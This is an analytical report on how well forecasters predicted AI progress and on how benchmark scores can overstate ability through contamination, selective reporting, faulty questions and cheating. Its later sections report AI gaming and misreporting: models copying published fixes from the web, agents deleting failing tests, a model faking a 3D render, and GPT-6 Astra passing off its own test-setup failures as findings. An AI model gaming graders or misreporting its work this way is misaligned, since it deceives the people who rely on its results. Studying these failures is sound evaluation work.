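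The rule's success does not show that forecasters should just have extended the trend in AI. It did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and few were about AI. In 2021, MATH's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and they thought that substantial progress would take better algorithms. Extending that trend would have led to the same mistake that Hypermind's forecasters made. Extending a trend can only work once the trend has started, and the jump from 7% to 50% came in a single step.

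### Forecasters who were not too slow

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. If forecasts are unbiased, the results should fall evenly across the forecast percentiles, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. Over all 69 questions they did, but errors in opposite directions had offset each other. The Metaculus community underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overpredicted economic indicators, though chance could explain that error.

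So the tournament supports the first premise but not the idea that forecasters are too pessimistic about everything to do with AI. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. But Prieto doubted that some of the other questions were very informative about AI. The computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

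These forecasts were not especially good. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Spreading belief evenly over the allowed range would score 0. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. An earlier Metaculus tournament, with forecasts from AI safety experts and some of the site's best forecasters, showed no bias on the 34 questions that had resolved, but these were too few to examine benchmarks separately.

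The scenario *AI 2027* is the best-documented case of forecasters expecting too much. In February 2026, its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, the figure was about 75% by July, and the range of 70–90% given in August suggests a still smaller error. The February figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the project considers this a worse indicator.

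Coding scores fell most visibly short of the scenario, which had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the project's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the project's published graph, which contained an error. The scenario also overestimated how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the project's estimate for early 2025 was already too high.

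If events move at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, they take about 1.5 times as long as forecast, and at 75% they take about 1.3 times as long. AI reached 50% on MATH in less than a quarter of the time Hypermind's forecasters expected. Correcting for these errors would lengthen the *AI 2027* timeline and shorten the MATH forecast. The *AI 2027* correction is much smaller, but it is based on an average over many predictions, while the MATH figure is the most extreme of four results in a forecasting contest.

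The scenario looks less accurate if judged against work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared its figures with the length of tasks that AI could complete at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google, and found them more than 100 times too high for both. This error is much larger than any on METR's own tasks, and it has more to do with how well test results carry over to real work than with how fast scores rise.

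### The record in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs an expert panel, which also produced the 2026 forecasts of AGI quoted earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

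Within weeks, a model reached a score that the panel had forecast for five years ahead. But the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 percentage points. One reader noted that when the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 was certainly a better model, solving five, but it added only two problems to those that some system could already solve. The question also counts the highest score on any set of problems, and the sets change over time, so an easy set can permanently raise the result even if later sets are harder.

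The panel's forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. If so, even that optimistic quarter may prove too cautious.

Todd, a member of the panel, gives a similar account of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025, Todd forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, nearly reaching the 2030 forecast more than three years early. This took roughly a quarter of the expected time, much as with MATH in 2022. According to Aigazine's summary of the panel's results, only 23% of the experts thought FrontierMath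 would be solved by 2030.

Forecasters had done better over a shorter period. In the 2025 survey described earlier, Epoch AI called the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year "basically right". That forecast looked only a few months ahead, and the same benchmark was a large surprise a year later. Todd blames two mistakes. Forecasters assumed that progress would slow partway towards its pre-2024 rate, and they treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, even though it is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who makes the second mistake will look accurate while scores are low, because the error in percentage points is small, but will be badly wrong a year or two later.

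Outside the benchmarks, forecasters' largest miss in mathematics was on unsolved problems. The panel gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had not expected it until about 2054.

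The panel also underestimated METR's time horizon, but by less. In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon so far was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, slightly below the experts' median with more than seven months of the year left. In October, Todd thought a forecast of about six hours was on track.

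Ajeya Cotra may have overcorrected in forecasting the time horizon at 50% success. Cotra's median forecast in January 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of 40 hours. In March, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November results put recent models at about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the January median was too low, but the March guess looks too high by a larger factor. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose.

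The measurements have become less certain. When Cotra revised the forecast, METR's estimate for Anthropic's latest model was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR then had only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". If a forecast missed by a factor of two on such a test, the error could be in either the forecast or the measurement.

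In the same month, the *AI 2027* group concluded that it had underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by November. The size of this miss is very uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the group could evidently underestimate AI's effect on research even though it had overestimated progress on a coding benchmark.

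### Which misses people hear about

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as having underestimated progress the most, with AI experts somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The ranking is a useful rough guide, but the groups overlap and change. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected METR's eight-hour milestone two years before the experts did. Steinhardt's results suggest that experience with the benchmark and practice at giving ranges matter more than which group a forecaster belongs to.

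The choice of forecasts can reverse the apparent bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only the prediction of Olympiad gold had come true. The other four were for advances that did not arrive on time, such as AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions become famous for being bold, so a list of famous ones will contain many overpredictions. Articles about how AI surprised everyone feature underpredictions instead.

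Timing creates another bias. A best score never falls, so a forecast that it will reach 33% by 2030 can be proved too low in 2025, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030 is over. Until then, all the known misses on such questions will be underpredictions, even if the forecasts were unbiased. This affects LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems. It also affects the Olympiad, because most of those forecasts would still be open if AI had not yet won a gold medal.

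Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid the problem if the analysis includes every question whose date has passed. In Steinhardt's contest, three of the four forecasts for 2022 were too low, though two were only slightly wrong. The tournament's forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were all too low. Forecasts in the 2025 survey were mostly close, but they were much too low on Cybench and too high by a smaller margin on SWE-bench Verified. The bias towards underprediction therefore remains on these questions, but it is strongest for generalist forecasters between 2021 and 2024.

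Those years also had fewer separate surprises than the number of published misses suggests. MATH and MMLU appear in almost every account of how forecasters underestimated AI. Hypermind, Samotsvety and Eli Lifland all underestimated progress on MATH, and the three misses were due to a single model, Minerva.

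## Contamination and other ways a score can overstate ability

The misses described so far are gaps between forecasts and published scores. If part of a score comes from something other than ability, that part is no reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is usually an accident. Companies train language models on text from much of the web, which is also where researchers post their benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how other people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and further datasets, so removing the original file from the training data doesn't remove every copy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes, including blog posts that work through the problems and developers who add test questions on purpose. Training adjusts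 the model to predict the next word of all this text. If the text includes a test question and its answer, the model can learn to produce that answer when given the question, and the scoring program will mark it correct.

Researchers can measure the effect by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They had people write new problems without AI help, and kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching the difficulty. In 15-minute sessions, 14 other people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new test, GSM1k, was no harder. Two language models too old to have been trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

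Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems, though the leading models of 2024 scored almost as well as before. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was partly responsible. But models that had memorised questions could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

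By late 2026, some models had memorised far more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, models that have finished their main training on text but have not yet learned to act as assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and kept writing after it answered. If it wrote out other questions from the same test with the official answers, it had almost certainly seen them in training. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, including a typing error ("examble") in one of them.

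Marking every reproduced question wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. A model from Xiaomi lost 5.0 points, and models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost 1.5 and 1.3. This method overcorrects for the questions it catches, because a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised. ERNIE's corrected score on HumanEval, for example, is under 4%, which is implausibly low as a measure of its programming ability. The method also misses any question that a model has memorised but doesn't reproduce, and it requires access to the base model, which the developers of the leading closed models do not provide.

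For closed models, researchers have to look for memorised text by prompting. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. All three reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave both for one problem after seeing only its identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't measure how many points that added to their scores.

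### Near copies and tuning to a test

Developers filter out exact copies of test questions, but a reworded question can teach a model the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for such near copies in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. A program picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one near copy of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters combined removed only 11% of the near copies of CodeForces problems and 0.6% of those of MBPP problems.

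Models do better on problems that resemble their training data. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least familiar problems in two coding tests. Exposure may not explain the whole gap, because familiar problems also tend to be easy. On CodeForces, Spiesberger and colleagues found near copies of easier problems more often.

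To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers split a benchmark in half, trained a model on rewritten versions of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one with no copies in the training data. When near copies made up a more realistic four in every 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles did not change, but that comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing on them before and after training. The researchers found no near copies of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the gain of 10 to 11 points is an estimate of how much near copies can raise a score, not of how inflated any published MuSR score is.

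A rewritten test like GSM1k can miss part of the problem if training on some questions also improves answers to new questions of the same type. A model could then do equally well on the old and new versions and still be no better at anything else. Detecting this requires a test that differs from the original in a way that should not matter to a competent solver.

MaxxBench, a set of altered coding tasks by Lo and Lo, is a test of this kind. Some of its changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on 89 tasks and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which would explain some of the drop. But Kimi also appeared to have information about another coding test that it should not have had. One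 task in that test asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden grading program checks the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi gave all four ranges, although the task does not mention them. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules like these on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

Tuning is harder to separate from real skill when the new test is also more demanding. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, compares six models on the old and new versions of its benchmark. Their scores were within 8 points of one another on the old version but spanned 22 points on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while SWE-2, which had been less than 5 points behind it, lost 26. The official solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code on average, so every model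 should have lost some points. Some may have lost more because their developers had tuned them to the old version, or because harder tasks reveal real differences that easier ones hide.

A model can also be good at coding tests and ordinary at other tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi-K3 scored about as well as the best models of mid-2026 on coding tests, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on most of LatchBio's biology tests. Kimi-K3 also kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none. A forecaster who was surprised by Kimi-K3's coding scores should have been less surprised by its general ability.

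### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

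Picking the highest of several ratings overstates ability even if the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, a competitor on the site, tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries got 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest rating among 27 identical models would be roughly 21 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

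These effects can change the order of models on a leaderboard, but they correspond to small differences in ability. On the usual rating scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of contests. Training on the site's own data has a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test in the same style rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

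Outsiders often can't tell how selective a published score is. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies publish coding scores with little information about the tools, prompts and number of attempts behind them. Some of the tests are also private. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced a 73.1% score for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without describing its contents. Benchmark milestones are especially vulnerable to selection because they usually depend on the highest reported score.

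### Faulty questions

Errors in a benchmark more often hide ability than exaggerate it. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a problem in a real program and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix fails if it calls the function something else.

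That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model working only from the descriptions would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 88%, so part of the apparent overprediction may have been due to faulty problems. Epoch AI doubted this explanation because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and at least one model had solved each of 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit suggests that the error rate is higher and that memorization may explain why models had solved so many of the problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required and the description left out, which it seems to have memorized from the program's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6 points, so a model that has memorized such details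 can outscore one that is better at programming.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems are broken. Between 4% and 9% of all its problems have tests so loose that an incomplete fix can pass, which raises scores. Most of the other broken problems penalise good solutions, so roughly a quarter of the benchmark seems likely to reject a correct fix. Yet the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models may have guessed some of the requirements that the problems didn't state, but some models were also getting answers from elsewhere.

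### Looking up the answer and fooling the grader

Many coding tests use bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are still online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, used an AI system to review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the model found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in a saved history of the project that the test's designers had left in place. After Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of this kind of copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular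 AI coding test is broken*.

Opus 4.8 copied the fix in 63% of its successes, but its score fell by only about a sixth when it could no longer do so. It could evidently have solved most of those problems itself. The share of copied answers is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's score depends on copying, which only a rerun without access to the answers can show.

The effect on trends is worse, because the newer model cheated much more. Cursor also ran both models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar problems in several programming languages:

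| Model | Answers within reach | Answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Gain | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

About 60% of the apparent progress between the two models disappears once they have to solve the problems themselves. This is an extreme case, since OpenAI's models lost 1 to 4 points on the same test. Blocking the internet may have removed some legitimate help, such as documentation, and Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated from the two Claude models' published scores would have projected more than twice the real rate of improvement.

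A system can also satisfy the grader without finding an answer. *ImpossibleBench*, which measures how often models exploit test cases, gives the example of an agent that deletes the failing tests instead of fixing the bug. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looks for subtler cases by giving agents one set of tests and withholding another. The visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. An agent that writes code just to pass the visible tests should fail many of the hidden ones.

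### New and unsolved problems

A model can't memorise an answer that nobody has written yet. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year, so AI systems did not win gold in 2025 by recalling the solutions, although practice on old problems no doubt helped. Unsolved problems provide even stronger evidence. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that by November 2026, AI had settled hundreds of important questions in mathematics and computer science on which experts had spent decades. One was a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which an OpenAI system solved in 88 hours. Forecasters who expected these results much later had underestimated a real ability.

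Even an unsolved problem should be checked for contamination, because a solution may exist that nobody has connected to it. When AI began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős earlier in 2026, sceptics suspected that few people had tried those problems or that similar solutions were already in print, but neither is plausible for a Millennium Prize problem.

Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Companies announce the problems their systems solve, often to promote a new model, but seldom the ones their systems fail to solve. A list of solved problems therefore shows what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. An employer would want to know the success rate, which benchmarks are meant to measure, despite their faults.

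Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Patel accepts that AI has been best at the parts of the subject where checking is easiest, such as finding counterexamples, and quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. The proofs show that AI can solve extremely hard problems when they are stated precisely and correct answers can be recognised reliably. They are much weaker evidence about work where the worker has to figure out what the problem is, or where people disagree about whether the result is good. Cognition says that coding models still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term consequences of a change, even though models of the same generation were proving major theorems.

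### How much of a miss is left

When a benchmark score beats a forecast, only the part of the gap that reflects real ability can be evidence about transformative AI. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 30% and forecasters expect it to rise by 10 points a year, to 50% in two years. But after two years a model scores 70%. The same model scores 64% on a fresh, equally difficult version of the test, which reduces the surprise from 20 points to 14.

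The effect on the date of transformative AI is smaller than that might suggest. The forecasters expected 70% after four years and 64% after 3.4 years. The actual wait was two years, which is 2/4 of what they expected for the published score and 2/3.4, or 59%, for the fresh one. If they had put transformative AI 40 years away and the transfer coefficient is 0.5, the published score gives a corrected wait of 40 × (2/4)^0.5, or 28 years, and the fresh score gives 40 × (2/3.4)^0.5, or 31 years. Ignoring the contamination would therefore make the estimate between two and three years too early. An error in the transfer coefficient could easily have a larger effect. Lowering it to 0.3 raises the wait based on the fresh score from 31 years to 34.

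The calculation assumes that the forecasters did not anticipate the contamination. If they had already allowed for six points of it, their forecast of a published 50% implied 44% on a fresh test. The model scored 64% on the fresh test, so they still underpredicted it by 20 points. Some forecasters did make this kind of allowance for SWE-bench Verified in the 2025 survey, so subtracting all the inflation from a miss can correct for it twice.

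The 38-point miss on MATH in Steinhardt's contest is too big for contamination to explain easily. Subtracting 8 points, about as much as the worst models lost on GSM1k, would still leave a miss of about 30 points. Contamination would have to account for three-quarters of the score to explain the whole miss. The evidence on whether models have memorised MATH is mixed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found no leaked questions from a 500-problem version of MATH in any of the four base models it tested, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that suggested substantial contamination, even in leading models.

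The miss on MMLU is easier to doubt, since it was only about 10 points and the multiple-choice questions are widely available online. When Meta checked Llama 2 in 2023, it found significant contamination in more than 16% of the MMLU questions.

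## From test scores to competence at a job

Even a model that earns its score fairly may be unable to do the job that the test questions came from. To compare many systems, researchers have to divide work into tasks that each system can attempt alone and that graders can score consistently. These tasks leave out much of what makes a job hard.

### What a test removes from a job

Most tests state clearly what to do. METR designs its software tasks to be self-contained and well specified, but employees often have to work out what the task is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular work of Epoch AI's own staff. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run. OpenAI has set its own goals with the difference between defining a task and carrying it out in mind. In September,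 *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Benchmarks also favour work that a program can grade, and so does training. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill defined or slow to confirm. Models therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark.

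Jobs also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses that employers value people because they can learn such a task from a few corrections. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and training a separate model for every such detail would cost more than it saved.

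Jobs also involve coordinating with other people, which the main benchmarks hardly test. Patel's example of a job that AI could not yet do is preparing a small business's taxes, which involves chasing receipts across websites, emailing whoever owes an invoice and getting approval for doubtful expenses. METR's time-horizon tasks have not included this kind of back-and-forth with a person. Coordination may still turn out to be easy for AI, which can read a company's entire message history in minutes.

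In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) puts most weight on learning over months. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student. No student would learn to play, yet people improve a language model's work in much the same way, by rewriting its instructions. A model can pick up a user's taste during a session, but it loses most of this when the session ends. After more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, Patel rated the models five out of ten at simple language tasks and still paid a person to tidy transcripts, although a model could technically do it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person.

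An AI company could avoid some of this by teaching a skill once and copying it to every user. Patel accepts that this makes sense for web browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is particular to one company.

### Reliability over many steps

A system can be good at every part of a job and still seldom finish it. If a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, then

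chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ.

A system that gets 98% of steps right finishes a 50-step job 36% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right finishes it 78% of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, the better system would lead by only 1.5 percentage points. To finish 99% of such jobs, a system would need to get 99.98% of steps right.

People make mistakes too, but they notice many of them and try again. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of failed steps and the system gets one more attempt at each. The chance of getting a step right rises to *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. For a system that succeeds on 98% of attempts, the results are:

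| Checking | 50-step jobs finished |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Catches half of the errors | 60% |
| Catches 90% of the errors | 89% |
| Catches every error | 98% |

Good checking therefore helps more here than the improvement from 98% to 99.5%. This helps explain why AI agents have done so well in programming, where running the code reveals many errors immediately.

Retrying works in this calculation because the errors are random. If half of them came from steps the system could not do at all, it would finish only about 60% of jobs even with perfect checking and unlimited retries, and a person would have to step in for the rest. A check can also pass bad work, which is a serious problem when another AI does the checking.

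### Tests built from paid work

Several benchmarks now use tasks from real occupations. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. They call for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the model's file with a professional's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

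By this measure, AI caught up with professionals quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 70.9% in December 2025, counting wins and ties. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 three months later. These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on presentations but only 14% on plain text. Win rates also don't measure how serious a mistake is, so a loss over a slightly untidy chart counts the same as a loss over a ruinous error.

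The late-2026 scores are harder to interpret because they compare models with one another, not with people. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, on which Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. An employer can't learn from these ratings how many of the files would be good enough to use.

AI has done much worse on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and cost about $600. Three human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Scale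 Labs takes their majority vote and reports 94.4% agreement between them.

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval's tasks but on only 2.5% of these freelance projects. The projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, and many require an agent to use specialised programs to produce 3D models, video or sound. A forecast that "AI does professional work as well as professionals" could have been right or badly wrong in the same month, depending on which benchmark was used to judge it.

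The freelance scores have since risen fast. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Less than a year earlier, the best score was 2.5%. Some of the increase came from a better setup. The newer models could use more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI agent criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out.

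At a success rate of 15.8%, acceptable work is still expensive. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, a quarter of the average freelance price. If it spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, including the failures but not the cost of paying someone to identify the acceptable ones. Employers could do better by giving the model only the kinds of project it handles well, but a person would have to know which those are.

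Finding the good ones is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The center tuned it to earlier models, and on those its overall acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators. On GPT-5.5 it accepted 17.9% of the projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it accepted was not good enough. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see that the picture is fake, but opening it takes the same skill with software that the AI worker lacked. In the earlier calculation, a check greatly improved reliability because its errors were independent of the worker's. An AI checker with the same weaknesses as the worker would help much less.

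Epoch AI's staff tasks come closer to a real job because the models have to gather the context themselves. Hong and colleagues graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and no model's work was good enough to accept without revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a supervisor who read only the conclusion.

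The same exercise had included a basic chart-making task, but Epoch AI removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. A model that meets 65% of the requirements saves little work if a person must find and fix everything else, while one that meets all of them saves nearly all the work. On a given task, usefulness can therefore lag well behind scores for years and then catch up quickly.

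All of these tasks are still self-contained and clearly specified. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index improve, but they conclude that even high scores would not mean AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

### Experienced programmers

Programming offers the best chance to compare test scores with work, because AI scores highly on programming tests and programmers use it every day. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where AI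 was allowed.

That result is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, and it did not measure AI working alone. But it shows how misleading impressions can be, since the developers did not notice that they had slowed down. It also fits what Patel says about context, because the developers knew their projects so well that a capable AI without that knowledge was of little help.

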